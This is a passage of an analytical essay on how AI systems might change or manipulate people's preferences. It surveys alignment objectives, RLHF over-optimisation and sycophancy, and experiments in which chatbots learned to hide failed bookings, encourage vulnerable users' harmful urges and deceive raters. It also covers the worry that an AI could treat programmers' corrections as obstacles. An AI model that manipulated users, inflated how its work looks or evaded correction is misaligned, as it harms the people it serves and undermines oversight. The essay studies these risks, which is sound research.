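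That result depends heavily on the Boltzmann model, in which people are careless about small differences. It still fits the common experience that too much detail can make a decision harder. In a simulation, Emmons and colleagues had an AI hide some of five products from a buyer. The AI and the buyer each saw only part of what a product was worth. If the buyer chose almost at random, the AI did best to hide four of the five and so make the choice itself. If the buyer was more reliable, hiding that many wasted her knowledge of the products. The AI also had reason to hide more products when it had more private information.

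Emmons and colleagues avoid calling this deception. If the human knows the AI's policy, she can allow for it. The interference then makes her less certain but doesn't make her beliefs wrong. In the software example, a woman who knew the AI removed incompatible versions would learn more from the short list than from the full one. But few people will know an advanced AI's policy that well. Emmons and colleagues also stress that all the interference in their examples is for the human's benefit, which follows from their assumption that the AI is playing the game as well as possible.

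A real assistant would act on its estimate of what someone wants, so the same incentives would lead it to serve that estimate. Suppose an AI expects Maria to misjudge a long description of the implant and gives her a summary instead. If it understands her well, the summary will probably help her answer better. If it has wrongly concluded that she wants only pleasure, it may leave out that she would stop caring about her friends, and then take her consent as further evidence that it was right. Emmons and colleagues suggest that AI systems could show users when they are interfering and let them override it. Maria could then ask for the long description, but only if the notice gave her some reason to want it.

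## Can an objective avoid rewarding changes in what people want?

The AI in Armstrong's heroin model went wrong because it could not represent that it had changed what the man wanted. Designers could fix this by building preference change into the model. They would then have to decide which of a person's successive preferences the AI should serve.

AI systems can already change people's values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), chatbots steered people towards stricter or more lenient moral judgements, and the shifts lasted at least 14 days. Even asking a question has some effect, since *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of evidence that people partly construct their preferences while answering. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate rather than the equivalent death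 rate. An AI that asks Maria about permanent bliss may therefore influence her slightly by how it describes the offer.

### A model in which preferences can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote, Russell and colleagues, 2024) defines a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. Like the assistance game, it has states s, actions a and a reward function that depends on θ. But θ is now a person's "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects her judgements, and the AI's actions can change it. The rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state together. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), which scores what happens as someone in that cognitive state would.

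Suppose an AI can switch on a device that gives Maria permanent bliss for the fifty years she has left. She rejects the offer now, but would endorse it once the device was running. Her two sets of preferences score each year like this:

| | Ordinary year | Year in bliss |
|---|---|---|
| Maria before the device | +1 | −10 |
| Maria after the device | −10 | +10 |

By her present preferences, fifty ordinary years are worth 50 and fifty years of bliss are worth −500. By her later preferences, the ordinary years are worth −500 and the bliss 500. Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" when no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

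Designers could treat Maria's preferences as one more fact about the world and use a single reward function that depends on them. But they would still have to choose which preferences to use when scoring a year in which she starts with one set and ends with the other. Carroll and colleagues prove that once designers have made this choice, they can always rewrite the problem as an ordinary one with a fixed reward function, but the proof does not settle which preferences to use.

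### Eight answers to the same offer

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, which differ in whose scores count. The table applies them to Maria, assuming that without the AI she would never come to want bliss.

| Notion | What scores each year | Bliss | No bliss | Does the AI give her bliss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Her preferences at the start | −500 | 50 | No |
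| Natural shifts | The preferences she would have had without the AI | −500 | 50 | No |
| Real-time reward | Her preferences as each year begins | 480 | 50 | Yes |
| Constrained real-time | The same, but the AI may not alter how her preferences develop | Forbidden | 50 | No |
| Myopic reward | Her preferences now, for this year only | −10 | 1 | No |
| Final reward | Her preferences at the end, for all fifty years | 500 | 50 | Yes |
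| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designers choose | −500 or 500 | 50 or −500 | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have, each with a veto | Forbidden | Allowed | No |

Under five of the eight objectives, the AI would leave Maria alone. Designers could use any of those five if this offer were the only concern, but each fails in other cases.

Real-time reward has the person living through each year judge that year, which seems reasonable. It favors bliss for Maria because her objection counts for only one year, at −10, and her approval then counts for 49 years, at +10 each. Perhaps she should score the first year much lower if she objects so strongly. A score below −440 would prevent the operation, but the later Maria could respond by raising her own scores, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this contest has no natural end. Adding the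 scores also assumes that the two Marias' scores are on the same scale, which philosophers dispute.

The constraint stops the operation, but it also stops the AI from teaching Maria the piano if she would come to love playing. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the constraint leaves the AI with nothing to do.

Myopic reward protects Maria only if the first step looks bad to her. Suppose the device has a low setting that she would enjoy now, worth 2 points for the year instead of 1, and that after a year of using it she would want the full setting. A myopic AI would switch on the low setting this year and, without having planned it, the full one next year.

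Final reward assumes that people judge best in hindsight. It gives an AI the most freedom to manipulate them, because the earlier Maria's objections don't count. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF resembles this objective, since raters judge an answer after reading it. They also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate being one. An AI serving his final preferences pushes him to write until the last step and then lets him stop. Once he stops, he admires poets again, so he approves of the years he spent writing even though they made him miserable.

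An AI serving his initial preferences also makes him a poet and keeps him one, however unhappy he becomes. So ignoring later preferences doesn't remove every reason to change them, because giving someone what they want now may require changing what they want later. Initial reward can also keep someone wireheaded. If Maria had already been fitted with a bliss device that sometimes broke down, an AI that took her preferences at that point as its standard would repair the device every time, even if she begged the AI not to during each breakdown.

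The natural-shifts notion avoids some of this by letting the standard change as it would have without the AI. But people's preferences can also get worse without an AI. If Maria would have had more than about a 35 per cent chance of wanting bliss in each year without the AI, perhaps through addiction, giving it to her would have the higher expected score.

Privileged reward works if designers know which preferences are the right ones. Carroll and colleagues put Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition in this category. Using it would require designers to work out what Maria would want if she knew more, which is difficult.

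ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. "UD" stands for "unambiguously desirable", which means that the AI's policy is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass this test, the AI picks one that it cannot improve by one set of preferences without making it worse by another. The rule excludes the device because it fails the test by Maria's present preferences. But the test also includes preferences that only the AI could produce. If some drug could make Maria hate books, the rule could stop the AI from buying her a novel today. The rule may therefore let an AI do less for people when it has more ways of changing them.

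### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight notions either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. They support this with two mathematically identical stories. In one, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He objects beforehand but is glad afterwards. In the other, an AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on her phone. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has exercised, she wants the AI to nudge her whenever she is tired.

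Most people would want the AI to leave Bob alone, and many would want it to nudge Diana. But a rule that uses only the states, probabilities and scores must treat Bob and Diana the same way. Maria's case has a similar structure, so a general rule that lets the AI help Diana against her present wishes may also let it wirehead Maria.

One could object that the model leaves out whatever makes the two cases different, such as whether the AI persuaded the person through their reasoning or bypassed it. Carroll and colleagues accept that a model could include this in principle, but doubt that anyone could elicit all the relevant information from people. Their examples are also very small, so they show that each notion can fail but not how often it would. But the notions fail even though the examples assume that the AI knows every reward function and exactly how its actions change them. A real AI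 would have to learn all this, and better learning alone would not solve the problem.

### Planning further ahead, or less far

Some researchers have suggested giving AIs short planning horizons, so that they can't gain from changing people. Others have suggested long ones. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects of a longer horizon.

A longer horizon allows forms of influence that take many steps, such as slowly changing someone's politics. It also gives the AI more time to make up for reward lost while influencing someone. With a horizon of two years, real-time reward scores bliss for Maria at −10 + 10 = 0 and ordinary life at 2, so the AI leaves her alone. With three years, bliss scores 10 and ordinary life 3, so it makes the change. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases with two sets of preferences and an irreversible change, such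 as permanent bliss. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average available without it, an AI maximizing real-time reward will make the change whenever its horizon is long enough.

The third effect works in the other direction, because a longer horizon can reveal harms that a shorter one misses. Clickbait gets clicks but later loses readers' trust, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. A longer horizon would reveal no such harm from permanent bliss, because the later Maria always gives it a high score.

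*MONA* (2025) proposes an AI that maximizes only its immediate reward plus the approval of an overseer, who can consider where each action will lead. An overseer who saw where the low setting would take Maria could refuse to approve it. The paper proves that this AI has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner has an incentive to control all of them. But the AI still has an incentive to control the approval it gets at the current step, so the method works only if the overseer is hard to manipulate.

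### Taking away the incentive

Designers could try to stop the AI from using changes in people's preferences to raise its score, instead of choosing the right preferences. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. One of their main examples is a person's preferences.

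Their method starts with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The AI's action affects Maria's circumstances and also what she wants, and both affect the score. An AI can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to its score. Farquhar and colleagues remove the arrows that lead from the action to her preferences in the calculation that scores the action. If a is the action under consideration, ā is some default action and Z_ā stands for the preferences she would have had under the default, the AI maximizes the expected value of

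U(a, Z_ā)

instead of U(a, Z_a). Everything else responds to the action as it really would. For Maria, the default is to leave her alone, so her present preferences score every year of bliss, and the device is worth −500. The AI can predict that she would come to love it, but the prediction adds nothing to the score. The "counterfactual" learning methods of Armstrong and colleagues, described in the previous section, are a special case of this approach.

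Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a small simulated world where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short route, while an agent with a path-specific objective takes the long one, because it calculates its reward as if the person will stay in the way whatever the agent does.

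When the researchers made the agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident, then took the short route because the way was clear. That may be sensible in this case, but similar behaviour is more worrying when a person's preferences have been changed. If a hospital drug left Maria craving bliss, an AI that took her preferences as it found them would treat the craving as its new starting point.

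In a second test, simulated recommendation systems chose articles for ten types of user, who became more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it, because accurate recommendations kept showing users the same topics. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues say that removing an AI's incentive to manipulate something delicate makes the AI safe only if that thing is also "stable", meaning that ordinary actions are unlikely to damage it by accident. They know of no general way to prove that something is stable.

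An AI of this kind has no incentive to change Maria's preferences or to protect them, because it evaluates its actions as if they had no effect on what she wants. Suppose a painkiller works well but makes her indifferent to her friends. The AI would calculate that she still wants to see them and still does, so it would treat the drug as harmless. To catch this damage, designers would need a separate safeguard that predicts how the AI's actions will actually change people's preferences.

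The calculation is also hard to carry out. Apart from effects within a single step, experiments can't measure the quantities it needs, because nobody can observe Maria with the drug but with the preferences she would have had without it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest using simulations or extra assumptions. Designers must also decide which parts of a person's mind are delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as a complicated ethical decision.

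### Averaging over a person's selves

Philosophers have faced the same question about choices people make for themselves. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew argues that someone whose values will change should decide using her current beliefs and a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. In a blog post, *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he says he wrote the book after a long period of deciding whether to adopt a child. His present values might favour staying childless, while his values as a parent might favour having adopted. He proposes treating himself as a collective of different selves.

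An AI could apply the same rule for Maria. Switching on the device is 550 points worse by her present preferences and 1,000 points better by her later ones, so the weighted average is higher with the device on if her later self has a weight above about 0.35. Pettigrew spends the second half of the book on how to set these weights.

Counting every year of Maria's life equally gives no stable answer. If she is thirty and the AI switches on the device, she counts as opposed to bliss for 31 years of her life and in favour for 49. Her later self has a weight of 0.61, so the operation scores higher on the weighted average. If the AI leaves her alone, the later self never exists, and leaving her alone scores higher. An AI using this rule could therefore justify either choice by the selves that the choice produces. A person deciding whether to adopt faces a similar problem, but an AI that can create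 very satisfied selves at will could exploit it much more systematically.

Designers could give less weight to selves whose values the AI had produced by manipulation. That would protect Maria, but designers would first need to define manipulation. The average would then settle only cases where every change was legitimate.

### Norms for an assistant instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think the difficulty comes from making preferences the target at all. If someone's preferences change because she has learned something, an AI can aim at what she would want if she were informed. But when they change through drift, choice or adaptation to bad circumstances, the later preferences may be no better informed than the earlier ones, and preferences alone can't settle which should count. They also object to averaging over a person's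 momentary selves, since this ignores what makes her one person with a life to lead.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI should meet the standards appropriate to its role, as people expect a doctor or a teacher to do. In their view, an ideal general assistant is uncertain about what the user values and avoids assuming that what it knows applies in unfamiliar situations. When a choice is hard, it helps the user make an informed decision without claiming to know which option is best. It lets the user's values develop without manipulating them, and it respects other people. Developers would train it on human judgements about good assistance, and the people affected would negotiate the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that RLHF already works partly this way, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether it satisfies their own preferences.

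Under these standards, an assistant would not switch on Maria's device against her wishes, even if she would approve of it afterwards. Her later approval wouldn't make its conduct better, so it would have no reason to produce it. This is an advantage over real-time and final reward. The standards could also allow the trainer to encourage Diana without allowing the device, since encouragement leaves her free to stay on the sofa.

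But most of the difficulty now lies in defining "without manipulating them", and Carroll and colleagues could not find a mathematical line between manipulation and fair influence. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of how people's moral preferences shift over time, similarly argues that an AI should follow some changes and perhaps ignore others, such as when someone has stopped considering all the information. To tell these apart, designers have to understand what caused the change.

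*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, has a practical version of the distinction. Under its guidelines, a change of values is not distortion if the user reflects on the AI's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the result is authentically hers. After the operation, Maria might sincerely report that her love of bliss felt authentic. But an assessor would also have to look at how she came to have it, and would find that a device had put it there without any reflection on her part. The forced operation is therefore easy to judge, but it would be much harder to judge a year of friendly conversations in which an AI described bliss accurately, slightly more often than necessary, and Maria thought carefully about everything it told her.

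Kanwal and Tran go further and want designers to govern how preferences develop. They ask that people's values remain coherent, well informed and protected from manipulation, and that people endorse the changes on reflection. These seem sensible conditions for an AI that talks to someone every day for years. But someone still has to decide which version of Maria must endorse the changes, and a Maria in permanent bliss may not reflect at all.

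Role-based standards also leave open the case where Maria asks for the device herself, after careful thought and with no pressure from the AI. A good assistant might treat this as a hard choice that belongs to her, but whether it should help would depend on standards that people have not yet agreed on. Those standards might forbid assistants from installing anything that ends a person's ability to change her mind, as some people would want for irreversible bliss. Such a rule would protect Maria however persuasive her later self might be. But the standards can change too, and AI systems that talk to millions of people could gradually influence what the public regards as good assistance. Carroll and colleagues note that their model extends naturally to a society's changing values, where the question of whose judgement counts would arise again.

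## Does training on human feedback give the same protection?

Role-based standards and path-specific objectives are mostly proposals, but companies already use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Like Russell's approach, RLHF starts from what people choose, but it leaves out most of what protected Maria in the off-switch game.

### How RLHF works

Developers start with a language model that already writes fluent text. They give it a prompt, collect two answers, A and B, and ask a person which is better. After many thousands of such choices, they fit a reward model r, which gives each answer a number, so that it predicts the choices as well as possible under the formula

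P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

This is the Boltzmann model applied to two options. If 70 per cent of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the fitted difference in reward is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

The developers then train the language model to score well on r. As Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe it, the usual objective is the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the ideal solution, each answer's probability changes according to

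P_new(answer) ∝ P_old(answer) × exp(λ × r(answer)).

Here λ sets how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose the original model was equally likely to give A or B, and λ is 5. After training, the odds of A over B are (7/3)^5, or 69 to 1, so the model gives A about 99 per cent of the time, even though only 70 per cent of raters preferred it.

### What an assistance game has that RLHF lacks

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) note in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that RLHF can be seen as a special case of an assistance game in which the human acts only by stating preferences. They also cite a proof that unlimited comparisons contain enough information to identify the best policy if raters see everything that happens and err only as the Boltzmann model predicts.

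But the standard algorithm doesn't record uncertainty about what people want. When there was a 70 per cent chance that Maria wanted only pleasure, an AI in an assistance game could calculate that asking her was worth 7 and operating without asking was worth only 1. A reward model that had learned the correct average would contain the value of 1 for operating, but not the information needed to calculate the value of asking.

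The trained system would then ask Maria only if raters had scored the question itself above 1. If they found questions tiresome, it would recommend the operation. Developers can instruct raters to reward questions, or fit several reward models and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. RLHF does not require either precaution, so the protection depends on developers choosing to add one.

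Another difference is that the AI's reward in an assistance game depends on how Maria's life goes, whether or not she notices, while in RLHF it depends on what a rater thinks of an answer. A bad outcome that looks good to the rater therefore earns a high score in RLHF.

### Pushing too hard on an imperfect score

A reward model is only an estimate, and training favors answers that it scores highly, including any it scores too highly by mistake. Over-optimization happens when further training keeps raising the score but makes the answers worse by the standard the score was meant to represent.

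Suppose half of a model's answers are honest and half are flattering. Every honest answer scores 1. Flattering answers score 0, except for one in a hundred that the reward model wrongly scores at 5. The formula above gives the following results:

| Strength of training (λ) | Share of answers that flatter |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 1 | 48% |
| 2 | 97% |

Honest answers score much higher on average, and light training reduces flattery. Developers who checked at 0.5 would conclude that the training was working. With stronger training, the few overrated answers replace all the others, although they made up only half a per cent of the original model's output.

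Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, agreeing with a user's stated or implied belief even when it is wrong. They prove that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when answers showing it have a higher average exp(λr) than the other answers. The exponential gives great weight to the highest scores, so a few very high-scoring answers can reverse the direction of the change, as they do in the table. Drawing many answers from the original model and keeping the highest-scoring one has a similar effect.

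They trace the problem to raters who favour agreement. In their experiments, reward models often scored agreement above correction, and this changed the trained models' behaviour in every configuration they tested. Their remedy subtracts just enough reward from agreeing answers to stop sycophancy from rising, while otherwise staying as close as possible to ordinary training. Developers would have to recognize and label any other fault before they could use the remedy against it.

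### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang and colleagues examined what an AI learns from RLHF when raters can't see everything it does. For example, an AI assistant may browse the web or run programs while the user sees only a summary. Lang and colleagues assume that the rater forms a belief about what probably happened and compares answers on that basis. Under that assumption, standard RLHF trains the AI to maximize how good its work looks to the rater.

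They prove that if such an AI learns a policy worse than the best one available, that policy must show at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, the AI scores better by making the rater overestimate its work more than the best policy would. In overjustification, it corrects the rater's underestimates, but doing so makes the true result worse. They illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was thorough, leaving no time to plan next week's.

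In their main example of the first fault, an assistant has to install a piece of software and can suppress the error messages if the installation fails. Suppose a visible failure is worth −5 to the user, a hidden one −6 because she will waste time before discovering it, and no attempt 0. When the log shows nothing about the installation, the rater thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90 per cent chance that it never tried, so she gives it a score of −0.6. Hiding the error therefore raises the assistant's score by 4.4 points while making the user 1 point worse off. It would lower the score only if the rater thought the probability of a hidden failure was above 5/6.

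The same thing could happen to Leila. If raters saw only her relief, an AI could score well by forging letters from her son's school. It could also overjustify, by spending its time proving each day that the boy was well instead of finding him a better doctor.

Developers can try to model what the rater sees. When Lang and colleagues did this in four small simulated cases, the AI learned the best policy in three, although they attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the rater's choices fit more than one reward function, so the AI could not have identified the right one even with a perfect model of her beliefs.

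Letting raters see everything would solve this problem but not wireheading, because Lang and colleagues assume that the raters' preferences stay fixed.

### Chatbots trained to please simulated users

Users can also supply the ratings, and an AI can influence a user during the conversation she rates. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a chatbot learns from such ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave the chatbot a thumbs up or down. The researchers then retrained the chatbot on those ratings over several rounds.

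| Conversation | What earned a good rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user in therapy is tempted by drugs, theft or violence | Support for the urge | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| A booking fails, and the user can't see the error | Not mentioning the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the harms, so that more users tried it |
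| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The third case comes closest to wireheading, because the chatbot earned higher ratings by steering people towards something that would make them feel good. Williams and colleagues admit that this setting was unrealistic.

They then made only some of the therapy users easy to exploit, usually by describing them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users were only 2 per cent of the total, the chatbot learned to recognize them and encourage their urges, while giving everyone else sensible advice. If Tom were among the 2 per cent, the chatbot would tell him to take his drug, and its average behavior across all users would hardly change. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the problem.

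Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety examples improved the model's scores on the safety tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up 75 per cent of the training data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better. But in the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to discourage people from travelling, which is harder to detect.

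No real person took part, so the 2 per cent figure shows how small a vulnerable group can be and still be harmed, not how many such people exist. Williams and colleagues mention another 2024 study in which RLHF taught models to mislead human raters about facts and computer code, a milder version of the same effect. They also point out that paid raters are safer than users in one respect, because a chatbot usually has no information about the particular rater who will judge it and so can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

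Personalization removes that safeguard. The knowledge an AI would need to serve each person's own preferences would also help it manipulate that person. Even *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a system that knows someone's values and weaknesses could gradually shift that person's preferences towards whatever suits the system's owner.

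Tests of newer models have not settled the question, partly because researchers used a different method. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six leading language models in 13,590 scenarios, including bargaining, selling a faulty product and sorting someone's e-mail. The most manipulative model in debates was the least manipulative in sales. Across five tasks, a model's rank for manipulation in one task barely predicted its rank in another, with an average correlation of 0.055.

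In the e-mail task, the models had a hidden instruction to bury messages on an inconvenient topic. Anthropic's Claude almost never did so, while four of the other five models often did when the prompt permitted manipulation. So capable models don't all manipulate people whenever they have a reason to. But Zaman and colleagues tested finished models, so their results can't show how further training on users' ratings would change the models. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also tests finished models, but it involves real people in the United States, Britain and India and measures changes in their beliefs and decisions about health, finance and public policy. The best-known case of feedback from real users changing a deployed model is OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025, which the next section describes.

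### Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two influential reinforcement learning researchers, want to move away from raters' judgements altogether. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they object that an expert who rates a cake recipe is guessing how the cake will taste. They would rather train an AI on "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened afterwards, such as whether someone who ate the cake said it was good. Other possible signals include heart rate, exam results, profit, and pleasure and pain.

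No single signal would be enough for a general assistant, so Silver and Sutton propose two levels. At the lower level, the AI maximizes a combination of signals. For a user who wants to get fitter, these might be heart rate, sleep and steps taken. At the upper level, the user reports how satisfied she is, and the system adjusts the combination to improve those reports. They add in a footnote that one could view the user's feedback as the AI's single overall objective.

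This comes close to the happiness maximizer, and closer still to Hibbard's machine, which was to keep relearning what made people happy. RLHF has an accidental safeguard against wireheading that grounded feedback removes. A rater who reads a recommendation to give Maria an implant would judge it with an unaltered brain and probably reject it. Under Silver and Sutton's scheme, the feedback would come from Maria, who would report her satisfaction after the implant had altered her brain.

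Silver and Sutton argue that continual learning could make an AI safer, because it could notice when its behaviour distresses people and change course. If it began to turn the world into paperclips, people would object, and it would revise its reward function before it used up the Earth's resources. They concede that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when AIs act alone for long periods.

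The argument works for paperclips because people dislike being turned into them and can say so in time. After wireheading, however, Maria would report great satisfaction, so her feedback would give the system nothing to correct. Her friends might be distressed at losing her, and if the system took their complaints into account, those could count against the implant. But the system could also stop the complaints by giving her friends implants.

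### Byrnes's criticism

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to align AIs that learn by reinforcement, argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that a capable AI maximizing a user's fitness signals could force her to exercise without end, or take her step counter and attach it to a paint shaker. If the reward includes her feedback, the AI could force her to give good feedback. In a podcast, Silver had suggested that an AI with the overall goal of human well-being could learn from people's distress and happiness signals. Byrnes replies that such an AI could score better by modifying people to give more happiness signals and fewer distress signals.

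He doesn't think the upper level helps. He likens the user's choice among possible reward functions to finding a way through a "100-dimensional snake pit". If a powerful AI would do something terrible with any of them, using her feedback to pick the best one won't protect her.

Silver and Sutton's answer would be to correct the AI as problems appear. Byrnes agrees that this works now, and expects it to keep working and making money for some time. This approach fails once an AI can plan well enough to treat the programmers' corrections as one more obstacle. Such an AI could behave well until the programmers could no longer stop it. Giving the AI only short-term rewards might help, but it would give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

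Byrnes argues that every available reward function is dangerous by giving examples and challenging readers to write down a safe one, but he doesn't prove it. His examples about feedback and happiness signals are persuasive because changing the person is a direct way to change the signal. He is also careful about where his argument applies. He thinks people can be reasonably confident that the kindness of today's chatbots isn't a front, because chatbots take most of their behaviour from human writing, but he expects much worse from AIs that learn mainly by trial and error.

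### Would a trained system pursue its reward?

The argument so far has been about what would earn the highest reward. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that this doesn't show what a trained system will try to do, because reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is attending to rubbish and bins when the reward arrives, so the training strengthens its tendency to deal with rubbish. Even after the robot learns what the button does, it has no established tendency to seize the button.

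Turner adds that a robot that cared about tidiness would have a reason not to press the button, since pressing it would make the robot stop tidying. He thinks people avoid wireheading themselves for a similar reason. Cocaine would be highly rewarding, but people who have never taken it haven't had that reward reinforce a desire for it, and many refuse it because they care about other things. Evolution likewise selected people for leaving descendants without making that their main aim.

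By this reasoning, an AI rewarded under Silver and Sutton's scheme for pleasing meals and useful advice might come to care about cooking and advising well. It would then have no reason to use an electrode, no matter how much reward that would earn.

This is a serious reply to the claim that such an AI would inevitably wirehead its users, but it doesn't show that the AI would be safe. Turner's essay covers a class of training methods that do not plan with a model of the world, and he had not yet analysed what changes when training starts from a language model. He also allows that training on many different tasks may strengthen whatever the tasks have in common. For a general assistant that might cook, teach and book flights, that would be a satisfied user. An AI that came to care about satisfied users, rather than its own reward, could still have a reason to wirehead them.

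Byrnes also uses the example of people who avoid addictive drugs, but he draws a less comforting lesson from it. Their learned values have diverged from their brain's reward function, which is fortunate for them. An AI's values could diverge from its reward function in the same way, so a programmer who chose that function to control the AI could not easily predict what goals the AI would end up with.

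A system can also do harm without aiming at reward. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot earned good ratings for encouraging a vulnerable user's urges, so training strengthened that behaviour directly. When the researchers had the trained chatbot write out its reasoning, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

### What raters can catch

Defenders of RLHF can also reply that raters may mark down any manipulation they notice. A plan to put an electrode in someone's brain is hard to miss, and developers can tell raters to reject anything like it. Before this training, the model would rarely suggest such a plan, and Shapira and colleagues show that moderate training hardly changes behaviour that the original model almost never shows. I think this is a good defence against the crude version of wireheading for a chatbot that can only make suggestions.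 It is much weaker for an AI that acts out of sight, since raters can penalize only what they see.

Raters would also find gradual influence harder to catch, because they usually judge one answer or one short conversation at a time. If a companion chatbot told Maria on a hundred evenings that she deserved a rest and that her friends would manage without her, a rater who read only one of those messages might reasonably mark it as kind.

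## What have systems trained on clicks and approval done to their users so far?

Someone who rates one message at a time can easily miss gradual influence, but researchers can look for it by following real users for weeks. They have done so with recommender systems and chatbots, which both learn from people's reactions. Recommender systems choose what people see on social media and video sites, and they learn mainly from clicks and viewing time. Chatbots learn partly from ratings.

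### Why heavy use can mislead a well-meaning platform

People who give up social media for an experiment don't seem to become less happy, and some seem happier. One explanation is that platforms profit from attention and don't care whether users enjoy themselves. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that even a platform that cared only about its users' happiness could make the same mistakes. In the paper's analogy, a host who sees a guest absent-mindedly empty a bowl of crisps may refill it because he thinks she loves crisps, when she was hoping he would take the bowl away.

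Their model divides each user into two selves. The impulsive self goes on to the next item whenever the current one hooks it. The thoughtful self decides whether to open the app at all, and whether to leave when nothing has hooked the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the thoughtful self's preferences as what the user really wants. The model has four quantities:

- v, the average value of an item to the thoughtful self while it still wants more;
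- W, what the same time would be worth elsewhere;
- q, the chance after each item that the thoughtful self wants another;
- p, the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self.

The average session then lasts 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p) items, and its net value to the user is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In each formula, the first term covers the items she wants and the second covers those she sees only because she is hooked. If the net value would be negative, she stays away.

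Suppose Maria uses a video app with v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and the platform gradually makes its videos more compulsive:

| Chance that a video hooks her (p) | Videos per session | Net value to Maria |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length would see steady improvement until Maria suddenly left. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the setting that maximizes use leaves the user with no net benefit. But better videos could produce the same increase in use. If q rose to 0.9 and nothing hooked her, Maria would also watch ten videos per session, and they would be worth 10 to her. The platform can't distinguish these cases by session length.

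Compelling content can still be good, since people often value the things that hook them. The model also assumes that watching one video doesn't change what Maria wants from the next, so it explains how a learner could misread her preferences but not how the learner could alter them.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of Twitter, now called X, that compared what people engage with and what they say they want. The platform's ranking algorithm predicted whether a user would engage with each tweet, for instance by replying to it or lingering on it for at least two minutes. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent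 tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see more like them.

Overall, users preferred the algorithm's choices by 0.06 standard deviations, a very small difference. (A standard deviation measures how much answers typically vary.) But they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological list. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations, and made readers angrier. Yet in Twitter's earlier internal tests, people had spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it.

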